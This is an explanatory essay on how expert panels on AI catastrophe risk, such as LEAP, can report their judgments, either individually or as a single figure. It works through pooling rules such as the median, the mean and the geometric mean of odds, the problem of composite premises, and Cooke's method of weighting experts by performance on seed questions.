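# Reporting individual expert judgments or a single panel number for AI risk estimates

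## What a panel on AI risk can publish

Most published estimates of the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) summarize what experts believe. In a typical one from June 2026, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave a 10% chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. LEAP surveys computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers about once a month. The figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

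The 10% is the median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe if AI progress is rapid, and the institute defines both terms. A catastrophe means that over a tenth of humanity dies within five years, measured against the population when those years began. Rapid progress means that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. If AI instead remains a capable assistant, the median drops to 2%.

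The institute's post gives neither the number of experts who answered nor the range of their answers, and refers readers to the panel's website for more. Readers of the post therefore can't tell whether the experts clustered around 10% or split between 1% and 50%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) does describe the panel as a whole, counting 339 experts across the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Some 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risk, compared with 14% of the people invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of the people invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this and saw no meaningful change in the results. But those surveys covered the progress,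 scientific use and adoption of AI, and ties to effective altruism might matter more on a question about mass death.

A panel could disclose more or less than this. The choice matters because the estimates differ so widely. In *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the institute compares Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades with its own experts' estimate of a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050.

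### Why the estimates rest on judgment

Insurers can price car accidents from the record of past accidents, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2022) describes expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining experts' judgments, as a method for cases like this, where data are absent or uninformative. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives further reasons for uncertainty about AI. Outside researchers often cannot inspect a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, and even developers lack a full blueprint because they train these systems on data rather than designing them part by part. Tests of what a model can do help somewhat, but Touzet and colleagues treat a test score as an input to a risk estimate. The score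 does not show who will use the model, against what target, or how much damage will follow.

They also describe a risk as a chain of causal steps from a hazard to a harm. For an AI catastrophe, the chain is long. Somebody has to build a sufficiently capable system, its safeguards have to fail, the system or a person misusing it has to obtain the means to do enormous damage, and governments have to fail to stop it in time. These steps involve machine learning, computer security, politics and public health, among other fields. A conclusion built from premises in several fields is a composite claim, and hardly anyone is an expert on all of its premises. For example, in the written reasons from the June survey, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed over whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before anything killed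 a tenth of humanity. That disagreement is about politics, on which a professor of machine learning has no special standing.

The premises matter because two experts can reach the same estimate from different premises, and should then respond differently to the same evidence. Suppose that a catastrophe requires very capable AI, a loss of control over it, and a death toll above the threshold. One expert gives these steps probabilities of 20%, 20% and 50%, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Another gives 80%, 5% and 50%. Both arrive at 2%, though they disagree about the first two steps. If very capable AI then appears, the first expert should move to 10% and the second only to 2.5%.

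Some critics doubt that such numbers mean anything. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks P(doom), the popular shorthand for "probability of doom", as a made-up number. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* makes a more useful distinction between topics on which some experts know enough to make informed predictions and topics on which no such experts exist. AI catastrophe probably involves both kinds of topic. Security researchers can test whether safeguards hold, but nobody has a track record of predicting how governments respond to an AI disaster. A larger panel does not settle the matter. Rae and Alexander, in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, point out that using experts, and combining the judgments of several, makes people more confident in a safety analysis, and ask whether that confidence is justified. The median of 300 guesses looks more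 reliable than a single guess, but it may not be if nobody on the panel knows much about the question.

Giving up numbers has its own drawback, because readers can interpret the same words differently. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". One reader might take "meaningful" as 2% and another as 40%, and Christiano could later be right or wrong under either reading.

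### Reading the numbers

A probability here is a degree of belief. An expert who gives 10% is about as confident that the event will happen as they would be of drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten balls.

If five experts on a panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 60%, the median (the middle answer) is 2% and the mean (the sum divided by five) is 14.6%. If the most worried expert moves from 60% to 90%, the mean rises to 20.6% and the median doesn't change. To publish a single number, someone has to choose a pooling rule, a formula for combining the estimates, such as the median or the mean. That choice can greatly change the published number, since the mean of the original five estimates is about seven times the median.

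A quantile is the value at or below which a given share of answers falls. If a quarter of a panel answers 9% or less, then 9% is the 25th percentile. Quantiles can describe how much experts disagree or how unsure each expert is, and the two are easy to confuse. Murphy and colleagues asked experts what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. A quarter of the experts had a central forecast of 9% or less and a quarter had one of 30% or more, which shows how much they disagreed. The researchers also asked for each expert's own 25th and 75th percentiles, and the medians of those were 9% and 28%, which shows how unsure a typical expert was. The two ranges are similar here, but either can be wide while the other is narrow, as when very confident experts disagree strongly.

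Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30 in 100 of them happen. Nobody can measure calibration on forecasts of catastrophe by 2100, so any test has to use questions with earlier answers, and it is uncertain how far skill on those questions carries over.

### Five forms of publication

The imaginary panel of five could report its views in any of these ways, listed roughly from least to most disclosure about individuals.

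| Form | What the panel would print |
|---|---|
| Group figure | "The panel's median estimate is 2%." |
| Spread | "The median is 2%, the lowest answer 0.1% and the highest 60%." |
| Joint text with recorded dissent | "The panel considers a catastrophe unlikely. One member disagrees and considers it more likely than not." |
| Coded estimates | "Expert 1: 2%. Expert 2: 60%. Expert 3: 0.1%. Expert 4: 10%. Expert 5: 1%." |
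| Named estimates | The same five numbers, each beside its author's name |

A group figure is one number, or one distribution, published as the estimate of the whole panel. If the question is public, an outsider can check its wording and whether the panel's figures are consistent with each other. LEAP's figures are consistent. In the rapid scenario, the median rises from 1% by 2030 to 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, and it stays below the 15% for a catastrophe from any cause. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk carry at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, but LEAP's figure with no assumption about the pace of progress is only 0.3% by 2030. A reader has to find out whether both groups mean the same thing by "catastrophic" before concluding that they disagree.

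Some checks are impossible with group figures alone. The Forecasting Research Institute divided each expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by the same expert's probability of any catastrophe, and reports a median ratio of about two-thirds in the rapid scenario. Dividing the group medians, 10% by 15%, happens to give the same result, but the median of a set of ratios need not equal the ratio of two medians. Checking the reported figure therefore requires each expert's pair of answers.

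Publishing the range or distribution of individual estimates lets outsiders see whether the middle number reflects agreement. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which reports the answers of 277 experts, includes a forecast of AI's share of American electricity use in 2040. The median was 12%, but a quarter of the experts expected more than 20% and a tenth expected more than 30%. A grid planner would want to know about those higher forecasts. The report also quotes experts' reasons anonymously. However, readers can't use a spread to follow one person's answers across questions, so they can't check, for instance, whether the experts who expect the fastest progress also expect the most harm.

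A joint text with recorded dissent contains the conclusions that most of the panel accepts and a statement that one or more members reject part of them. Readers can check which conclusion is in dispute and, if the dissenters explain themselves, why. They may get fewer numbers than from a spread, so its place in the list is debatable. A list of members is not a substitute for the dissents. The UN's *Panel Members* page names all 40 people on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and gives their backgrounds, but it doesn't show how likely any of them considers a catastrophe.

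Coded estimates are individual answers published under labels such as "Expert 4". Outsiders can use them to redo the analysis with the mean instead of the median, leave out one expert to see how much the result depends on that person, look for people whose answers contradict each other, and score each expert once the outcomes are known. Risk analysts have long published such data. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report that the expert data from their line of elicitation studies up to 2006 became public in 2008. In AI forecasting, the Forecasting Research Institute has released anonymized data and code so that others can replicate an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree about AI risk look together for the sources of their disagreement. Readers need to know an expert's employer to check for conflicts of interest, but printing the employer and specialty beside the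 code may let colleagues in a small field guess who the expert is.

Named estimates remove that barrier. Harford reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. Anyone can look up where Hubinger works, compare the number with earlier statements, and ask for the reasoning. But a name does not make the question precise. Amodei's 25% and the LEAP experts' 2% concern different events over different periods, and knowing more about Amodei would not make them comparable. Hubinger and Amodei also gave their estimates in public debate, where people choose whether to offer a number, rather than on a panel that asked everyone the same question. Some panels do make their membership public. The Clark Center in Chicago runs several standing panels of economists, lists the panelists on its website, and took up the subject in the Clark Center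 Forum's *AI Risks* (2026).

### Transparency, traceability and accountability

People who call for more open panels often conflate transparency, traceability and accountability. Transparency means that outsiders can see the question, the individual answers, the reasons and the pooling rule. Traceability means that someone can find out which of these inputs was wrong. Accountability means that some person or body has to answer for the result.

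One mistake in LEAP's first results involved all three. In its launch post of November 2025, *Introducing LEAP*, the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, noticed that the question had asked what percentage of panelists would choose the rapid scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. An expert would answer "30%" whether nearly certain or barely confident that 30% of the panel would choose it. Similarly, forecasting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote is different from giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning. The institute had published the question's wording, so outsiders could find the error without knowing any panelist's name. The institute then corrected both the report and the post.

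If a panel publishes every final probability, with names, but leaves out the premises, readers cannot tell whether a bad forecast came from a wrong view of the technology or of politics. Sometimes only the organization that ran the panel has the information needed to trace an error. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute matched the answers of 264 people who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale twice, nine months apart. The paper reports that 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. The institute can look up who these people were and how their other forecasts fared, but its readers cannot.

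LEAP lists "accountability" among its principles, meaning that its forecasts are verifiable and that the institute can track whose predictions prove most accurate. This makes panelists traceable by the institute. They are also accountable to it in one respect, since it pays prizes for accuracy, but that arrangement is private. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, is closer to public accountability. Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters, generalists selected for a record of accurate forecasts, had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. These results are for groups, so no individual member has to explain a forecast. Todd also revisited predictions published under Todd's own name in March 2025 and conceded that the numbers had been too low.

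## How separate judgments become one number

Suppose five panel members put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The mean of their answers is 17.2% and the median is 5%.

Another pooling rule, the geometric mean of odds, takes more work. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, p / (1 − p). A probability of 20% means odds of 0.25, and 60% means odds of 1.5. The panel's organizer multiplies the odds of all n experts together, takes the nth root, and turns the result back into a probability:

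O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and then p = O / (1 + O)

Here the odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1.5. Their product is about 0.0000002, and its fifth root is 0.0457. Converting those odds back gives a probability of 4.4%.

The same five answers can therefore appear in a headline as 4.4%, 5% or 17.2%, a roughly fourfold difference.

The rules differ because they respond to different kinds of disagreement. The mean is almost the same whether an expert answers 0.1% or 1%, since the two are less than one percentage point apart. It depends heavily on the most worried expert, whose answer contributes 12 of the 17.2 points. The geometric mean of odds works in ratios, so very low answers affect it strongly. If the most skeptical expert moves from 0.1% to 0.001%, it falls from 4.4% to 1.8%, while the mean stays at 17.2%. If any expert answers exactly zero, the geometric figure is zero,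 whatever the other four think.

The choice between the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds matters much less when everyone's estimate is somewhere near the middle of the scale. In *Opinion Pooling*, a 2024 survey of the field, Elkin and Pettigrew imagine three epidemiologists who are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be eradicated by 2030. The arithmetic mean of their estimates is 50% and the geometric mean of odds is 49%. Estimates of AI catastrophe run from well under 1% to above 50%, and the two rules give more divergent results over that range.

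Very different panels can also share one median:

| Panel | Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close agreement | 4%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 6% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Wide spread | 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 60% | 5% | 17.2% | 4.4% |
| Two camps | 0.1%, 0.1%, 5%, 90%, 95% | 5% | 38% | 8.9% |

A government can reasonably plan around 5% if the figure comes from the panel in close agreement. If it comes from the panel split into two camps, the government would do better to find out what the camps disagree about, since only one member believes anything close to 5%.

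When a question has more than two outcomes, the median probabilities can also fail to add up to 100%. Suppose three experts assign probabilities to slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. One gives 60%, 30% and 10%, another gives 10%, 60% and 30%, and the third gives 30%, 10% and 60%. The median for each outcome is 30%, so the three medians add up to 90%. The organizer then has to rescale them or publish them as they are.

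### Distributions, private evidence and discussion

Experts often give a whole distribution, for example over the year in which some capability will arrive. The usual way to combine distributions is the linear pool, which *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes as the prevalent method. For any event A, the pool's probability is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities:

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + w₂P₂(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A)

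The weights are zero or more and add up to 1. With equal weights and a single event, this is just the arithmetic mean. Elkin and Pettigrew also consider giving less weight to the epidemiologist who is 70% sure, because that person doesn't work directly on polio. With weights of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, the group figure drops from 50% to 46%. (Performance weighting sets such weights from tested accuracy.)

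A linear pool keeps disagreements visible as long as readers see the whole distribution. If one expert is sure that a capability will arrive between 2028 and 2032, and another is sure it will arrive between 2043 and 2047, the pool puts half its probability in each period and none in between. Readers who see only the average get a date in 2037, which both experts rule out.

All these rules produce some kind of average, which is sometimes the wrong way to combine judgments. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a case from the philosopher David Christensen in which a doctor is 97% confident about a drug dose and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident. Averaging the two would make the doctor slightly less confident. But if the colleague reached that view separately, the doctor should probably become more confident, because there are now two reasons to trust the dose.

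Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, recommend multiplicative pooling for experts who share some background knowledge but otherwise hold entirely separate evidence. Suppose that all of them would have given the same odds, o₀, before seeing their private evidence. Dividing an expert's current odds by o₀ shows how far that person's evidence moved them. Multiplying the starting odds by all of these factors gives the group's odds:

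O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ) / o₀ⁿ⁻¹

The result depends heavily on the starting point. If the five AI experts all began at 5%, the rule gives 2.5%. If they all began at 1%, it gives 95%, because the 20% and 60% answers then represent strong evidence of danger, which together far outweighs the evidence behind the 0.1% answer. The 95% is not fit to publish, because AI experts have read many of the same papers and talked to many of the same people, and multiplying their odds counts that shared evidence several times. Dietrich and List point out that the justification for the rule fails when private evidence is correlated. Still, the example shows how much the result depends on what each expert knew that the others didn't, which panels rarely record.

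Experts can combine their judgments through discussion. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, list the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) among the best-known general protocols used in health care. In SHELF, experts first write down their own judgments, then compare and discuss them with a facilitator. They try to agree on the distribution that a "rational impartial observer" would hold after listening to the discussion. They don't have to give up their own views, so the result is a compromise that they can all consider reasonable.

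Discussion can fix some problems that no formula can, such as when the expert at 60% was counting disasters that kill a million people and the others were counting only those that kill a tenth of humanity. But outsiders can't recompute the result of a discussion. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, warn that methods based on group interaction can fail to overcome troublesome group dynamics. A reader who sees only the final distribution won't know whether the panel heard a good argument or gave in to a senior colleague. Bojke and colleagues found little empirical evidence for most choices of method in the 16 guidelines they reviewed, and they recommend eliciting individual beliefs rather than relying solely on consensus. If a panel publishes its members' answers from before the discussion along with the agreed figure, readers can at least see how far the discussion moved the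 group.

### A conclusion with two premises

Composite claims create a further problem. Suppose a catastrophe requires both that AI becomes vastly more capable within twenty years and that people cannot control AI that capable. Expert A gives these premises probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while Expert B gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Both experts treat the premises as independent, so each multiplies the two probabilities and puts the chance of catastrophe at 9%.

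An organizer who asks only about the conclusion will report 9% and no disagreement. Asking about the premises would show that A and B disagree about both. Averaging their answers gives 50% for each premise, and multiplying those averages gives 25% for the conclusion, nearly three times what either expert believes.

To see where the gap comes from, split the possibilities into four:

| | Expert A | Expert B | Linear pool |
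|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Only the capability premise true | 81% | 1% | 41% |
| Only the control premise true | 1% | 81% | 41% |
| Neither true | 9% | 9% | 9% |

The linear pool gives each premise 50% and the conclusion 9%, but it no longer treats the premises as independent. If AI does become vastly more capable, the pool's probability that people can't control it drops from 50% to 18%. This makes sense for an outsider who doesn't know which expert to trust, because rapid progress would suggest that A is the better guide, and A expects control to work. Multiplying the two averages ignores this connection between the premises.

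Geometric pooling of the four rows has the opposite effect. It multiplies the two experts' probabilities in each row, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which gives 25% for every row. The premises stay independent, but the conclusion moves to 25% even though both experts said 9%. If the organizer applies the geometric mean of odds to the conclusion alone, the result is 9%. The result of geometric pooling therefore depends on how finely the organizer divides the possibilities. Elkin and Pettigrew give a simpler case, in which two people both put the chance of no rain at 50% but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. Pooling over heavy, light and no rain raises the group's probability of no rain slightly above 50%.

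9% and 25% may both be poor estimates. If A is an authority on AI progress and B is an authority on control, a reader might trust each of them on their own subject and multiply 0.9 by 0.9, which gives 81%. If their specialties are reversed, the same method gives 0.1 times 0.1, or 1%. A reader who sees only the 9% that both experts gave can't work out either figure.

Dietrich and List (2013), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, note that a consensus on a composite proposition can be "spurious", since the people who share it may not agree on any of the premises behind it. They propose pooling judgments on the premises first, then using the results and an estimate of how far the premises depend on each other to constrain the probability of the conclusion. The approach is attractive for AI risk, and premise-by-premise reviews of AI risk arguments collect the inputs it needs. But someone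 has to decide what counts as a premise, and Dietrich and List accept that no purely formal test settles this. They also show that when the premises have certain logical connections and the group has to respect unanimous judgments, each expert must have the same weight on every premise, so an organizer can't give A more say on progress and B more say on control.

### What each rule fails to preserve

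Mathematicians have studied these trade-offs for decades. Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, surveyed the work of that period and classified the proposed solutions, and the later surveys build on theirs. Researchers usually list the properties a good rule should have, then work out which rules have them.

One desirable property of a pooling rule is that the group's probability for an event should depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. Another is that if all members hold the same opinions, the group should hold them too. Dietrich and List (2014) set out a theorem, due to Aczél and Wagner in 1980 and McConway in 1981, that only linear pools have both properties when there are more than two possible outcomes. An advantage of the linear pool is therefore that the organizer can combine one question at a time, and can't change the group's answer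 to a question by adding others to the survey.

Taking the median separately for each outcome satisfies both of the theorem's conditions but isn't a linear pool, so it can't always produce coherent probabilities.

The linear pool also has drawbacks. Dietrich and List explain that giving an expert different weights on different events can break the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up. A linear pool can also make events dependent when every expert considers them independent, as happened with the two premises. The only exception is a pool that gives one expert all the weight, which the literature calls a dictatorship. Elkin and Pettigrew take this problem seriously because a group whose pooled probabilities violate the independence that all its members believe in can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Dietrich and List are less concerned. They doubt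 that a group needs to preserve accidental independence, and would protect only independence that reflects causal relationships.

The panel number can also depend on whether the organizer pools the experts' judgments before or after updating on new evidence. The two experts described earlier both put catastrophe at 2%, but they put the probability of very capable AI at 20% and 80%. If such AI appears, their estimates of catastrophe rise to 10% and 2.5%, which have a mean of 6.25%. If the organizer pooled their original judgments instead, the pool would give very capable AI 50% and catastrophe 2%, so the updated figure would be 2 divided by 50, or 4%.

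Geometric pooling avoids this. With these two experts, it gives 5.1% in either order. In *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, Genest proved in 1984 that, under certain regularity conditions, geometric pooling is the only rule for which the order never matters. *Support for geometric pooling* adds that, under certain assumptions, it gives the same result as full Bayesian updating on the other experts' announced opinions. However, geometric pooling can still change a probability on which all the experts agree.

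The failure of the linear pool may also be less serious than it looks. Elkin and Pettigrew describe Howard Raiffa's 1968 result that when an organizer updates a linear pool, the experts' weights shift in proportion to the probability each had given to what happened. In the example, the expert who gave very capable AI 80% ends up with four times the weight of the one who gave it 20%, so the pooled estimate is 0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 10% = 4%. Elkin and Pettigrew think this is reasonable, because the expert who gave the outcome a higher probability now has a better record. On that view, the mistake is to poll the panel again and go back to equal weights, which ignores what the outcome showed about the experts.

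| Rule | What it preserves | What it can fail to preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Median, taken event by event | Agreement on any one event | Probabilities that add up to 100% |
| Linear pool, including the mean | Agreement on any one event, coherent probabilities | Independence, and the same result whether updating comes before or after pooling |
| Geometric pooling over all outcomes | Complete agreement on all events, and the same result in either order of updating | Agreement on one event, independence in general, and the same result when someone divides the outcomes more finely |
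| Multiplicative pooling | The effect of one expert's private evidence, whether it arrives before or after pooling | Even complete agreement on all events |

Elkin and Pettigrew point out that no rule for combining judgments, except one that simply adopts a single member's, can preserve the members' agreement on the probability of an event, set that probability using only their probabilities for that event, and give the same result whether they update on new evidence before or after pooling. Dietrich and List conclude that no single rule suits every case. They think that procedural grounds can justify linear pooling, which takes a weighted average, as a fair representation of what the members think, but that epistemic grounds cannot. The mean of a panel on AI risk may therefore summarize its members' opinions fairly without being the best estimate of the risk.

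### The case against combining

Some researchers would rather not combine judgments at all. Keith (1996), writing about climate policy in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, argues that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. If one expert in five believes catastrophe is likely, that doesn't mean this expert has a 20% chance of being right.

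An equally weighted average still gives each person the same influence, so the result depends on who is invited. Suppose the organizer of the five-member panel adds five close colleagues of the most worried member, and all five also answer 60%. The mean rises from 17.2% to 38.6%, the geometric mean of odds from 4.4% to about 21%, and the median from 5% to 60%. If the newcomers have only repeated their colleague's reasoning, these increases reflect no new information about AI.

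The problem gets worse when the organizer has picked experts for their variety. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk based partly on *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, explains that most elicitations try to cover all the major perspectives in a field rather than draw a representative sample. That is a sensible way to discover the range of responsible opinion. But if an organizer includes one person from each of five schools of thought, the mean gives each school a fifth of the weight because of whom the organizer chose to invite.

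Morgan therefore thinks it is generally better to display the range of judgments than to combine them, especially when experts use very different models of the science, since a combined distribution may then represent nobody's judgment. His talk includes a 1995 elicitation in which he and Keith asked climate experts how much the average global temperature would change 200 years after a doubling of carbon dioxide. A policymaker who sees such answers side by side can ask which assumptions make one expert's distribution wider than another's. The talk also includes a later elicitation by Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues, which highlights the probability that experts gave to a climate sensitivity above 4.5°C. This upper tail, which a central estimate doesn't show, is often the part of the distribution that matters most for policy.

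Keith sees difficulty in combining expert opinions as a warning that the analyst may have chosen the wrong kind of analysis. He argues that too much climate policy analysis amounts to preparing tools for a benevolent world dictator who will weigh all the costs and benefits and then decide. No one has that role in climate policy or AI policy. In AI, a safety team decides whether to release a model, an insurer decides whether to cover a data center, and a legislature decides whether to require incident reports. The safety team needs to know whether particular safeguards will hold, and the panel's estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 does not help much with that. Keith instead proposes narrower analysis that relies less on combined opinion and produces more robust results.

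Morgan's firmest warning is that analysts should never combine experts' distributions if they intend to use them as inputs to a non-linear model, one whose output isn't proportional to its inputs. Suppose that a model predicts a blackout whenever a power grid suffers more than 100 serious cyberattacks a year. One expert expects 10 attacks and another expects 150. The average is 80, so the model predicts no blackout. If analysts instead run the model separately on each estimate, it predicts a blackout for the second expert's.

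The warning is somewhat broader than the arithmetic justifies. If the analyst feeds in the whole linear pool, with a 50% chance of 10 attacks and a 50% chance of 150, the model gives a 50% chance of a blackout, the same as the average of the two separate runs. The result can be wrong when the analyst reduces the pool to one value, or pools several inputs separately and loses the connections among each expert's answers. The two premises are a small example of this second problem. Multiplication is non-linear, and pooling the premises separately before multiplying them turned two estimates of 9% into 25%. Quantitative AI risk models that use pooled inputs can contain many such steps. The safest course is to run each expert's complete set of answers through the model, compare the outputs, and pool only at the end, if at all.

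### When one number is worth having

Averages have a good record, however. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) includes an annotated bibliography of more than 200 items. The paper's main conclusion is that combining forecasts can substantially improve accuracy, and that simple methods often work reasonably well compared with more complicated ones.

Part of the reason is mathematical. A common way to score a probability is to square the distance between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For any set of forecasts,

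(mean − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − variance of the forecasts

Since a variance can't be negative, the mean never scores worse than the experts do on average, and it scores better whenever they disagree. If no catastrophe happens, the five experts' average score is 0.081 and their mean scores 0.030. If a catastrophe does happen, the scores are 0.736 and 0.685, so the mean's score is better by 0.051 in both cases.

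This result only compares the mean with the average of the members' scores, so most members can still beat the mean. If no catastrophe happens, the experts who said 0.1%, 1% and 5% all do. A decision-maker who knew in advance that these experts were the better forecasters should have listened to them, so the case for using the mean depends on not knowing whom to trust.

Averaging estimates of quantities such as prices or dates helps most when the estimates fall on both sides of the truth. Elkin and Pettigrew report that this often happens in groups. If two people forecast 10 and 30 and the answer is 18, they miss by 8 and 12, while their average misses by 2. But if the answer is 40, they miss by 30 and 10, and their average misses by 20, which is no better than their average miss. AI forecasting has had this problem, since most groups underestimated recent progress. Averaging's track record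 also comes from questions with known outcomes, so it supports averaging forecasts of next year's AI benchmark scores much more strongly than averaging estimates of human extinction.

Another reply to Keith and Morgan is that withholding a group figure doesn't stop people from using one. Colson and Cooke note that a model or a decision often requires a single distribution for each uncertain quantity. An official who sees "0.1% to 60%" and has to write one number into a budget document will find one, perhaps the midpoint of about 30%, which is higher than any of the three rules gives. A minister who opposes regulation can quote the 0.1%, and one who favors it can quote the 60%. If somebody is going to pool the estimates anyway, it is better for the panel to do it with a rule it has published and can defend.

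The range also has formal support. A group can adopt a set of probabilities, such as everything from 0.1% to 60%, instead of a single probability. Elkin and Pettigrew find that methods of this kind satisfy more of the desirable properties on their list than linear and multiplicative pooling do, and that one method satisfies them all. But a very wide set may give little guidance to someone who has to act.

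Whether to report a single number or individual judgments depends on the question and on who will use the answer. A single number works well for repeated forecasts whose outcomes can be checked, when the experts interpret the question the same way and nobody knows who the best forecaster is. A forecast of next year's spending on AI chips meets these conditions. A single number is much harder to defend for a composite claim on which the experts reason from incompatible premises, and a panel that pools judgments on such a claim should also publish the premises.

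An organizer can check whether the choice of pooling rule matters for a particular decision. Suppose a regulator requires an emergency plan for any risk above 1%. The five experts' group figure is above 1% whether the organizer uses the median, the mean or the geometric mean of odds, so the regulator can act without settling which rule is best. If the threshold is 10%, only the mean exceeds it. The regulator should then look at the five answers and the reasons for them before relying on any of the three figures.

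## Weighting experts by tested accuracy

Equal weights make sense when nobody knows which experts to trust, but testing the experts can help find out. Roger Cooke developed a method for doing this, the Classical Model, at Delft University of Technology. An analyst asks experts seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know, and gives those who do well more weight in a linear pool. The method is named after classical hypothesis testing, the source of its main score. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviews 45 panels that used the method, on subjects that include nuclear accidents, volcanoes and the operational risks of banks.

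### From seed questions to weights

A study usually starts with a trial run on one expert to find questions that need rewording. The panel then meets to discuss the subject and practice on about five seed questions. After that, the analyst interviews each expert alone for half a day at most. Cooke and Goossens estimate that most studies take one to three person-months of work.

The seeds have to come from the experts' own field, because how well people do on general-knowledge questions does not predict how well they do in their specialty. In a study of dike failures, experts estimated the ratio of predicted to measured water levels for levels above 3.5 meters. The seeds were the same ratios at levels about 2 meters above the baseline.

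For each quantity, an expert states three quantiles: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. These divide the possible answers into four bins, to which the expert has in effect given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The calibration score measures how well the true answers fit those probabilities. If s₁ to s₄ are the shares of N seeds whose true values landed in each bin, and p₁ to p₄ are 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05, then

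T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

C = the probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom is at least T

An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. T is zero when the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they diverge. C is roughly the chance that an expert with accurate probabilities would do at least this badly through bad luck.

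Take two experts who each answer ten seed questions:

| | Below the 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% quantile | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Careful expert | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Overconfident expert | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

For the careful expert, T = 20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.1 ln 2) = 0.89. A chi-square variable exceeds that 83% of the time, so the score is 0.83. This is the highest possible score with ten seeds, because each bin must hold a whole number of answers. For the overconfident expert, T is 15.0 and the score is 0.0018. Six of the ten true values fell outside this expert's 90% ranges.

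An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges so wide that they are useless, so the method also scores information, meaning how concentrated the expert's distributions are:

I = the average over all seeds of [p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)]

Here r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the range that each bin covers. The range runs from the lowest to the highest value that any expert named, extended if necessary to include the true answer, with a margin added at each end. Suppose it runs from 0 to 100 and the careful expert answers 20, 40 and 70. The bins then cover 20%, 20%, 30% and 30% of the range, and the information is 0.39. If the overconfident expert answers 38, 40 and 43, the information is 2.40.

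An expert's weight, before the analyst rescales all the weights to add up to 1, is

w = C × I if C is at least α, and 0 otherwise

where α is a cut-off. If the answers above are typical and there is no cut-off, the careful expert gets 98.7% of the weight and the overconfident expert 1.3%. The second expert's answers are six times as informative, but the calibration score is about 460 times lower. Cooke designed the scores so that calibration would dominate in this way, with information mainly separating experts who are about equally well calibrated.

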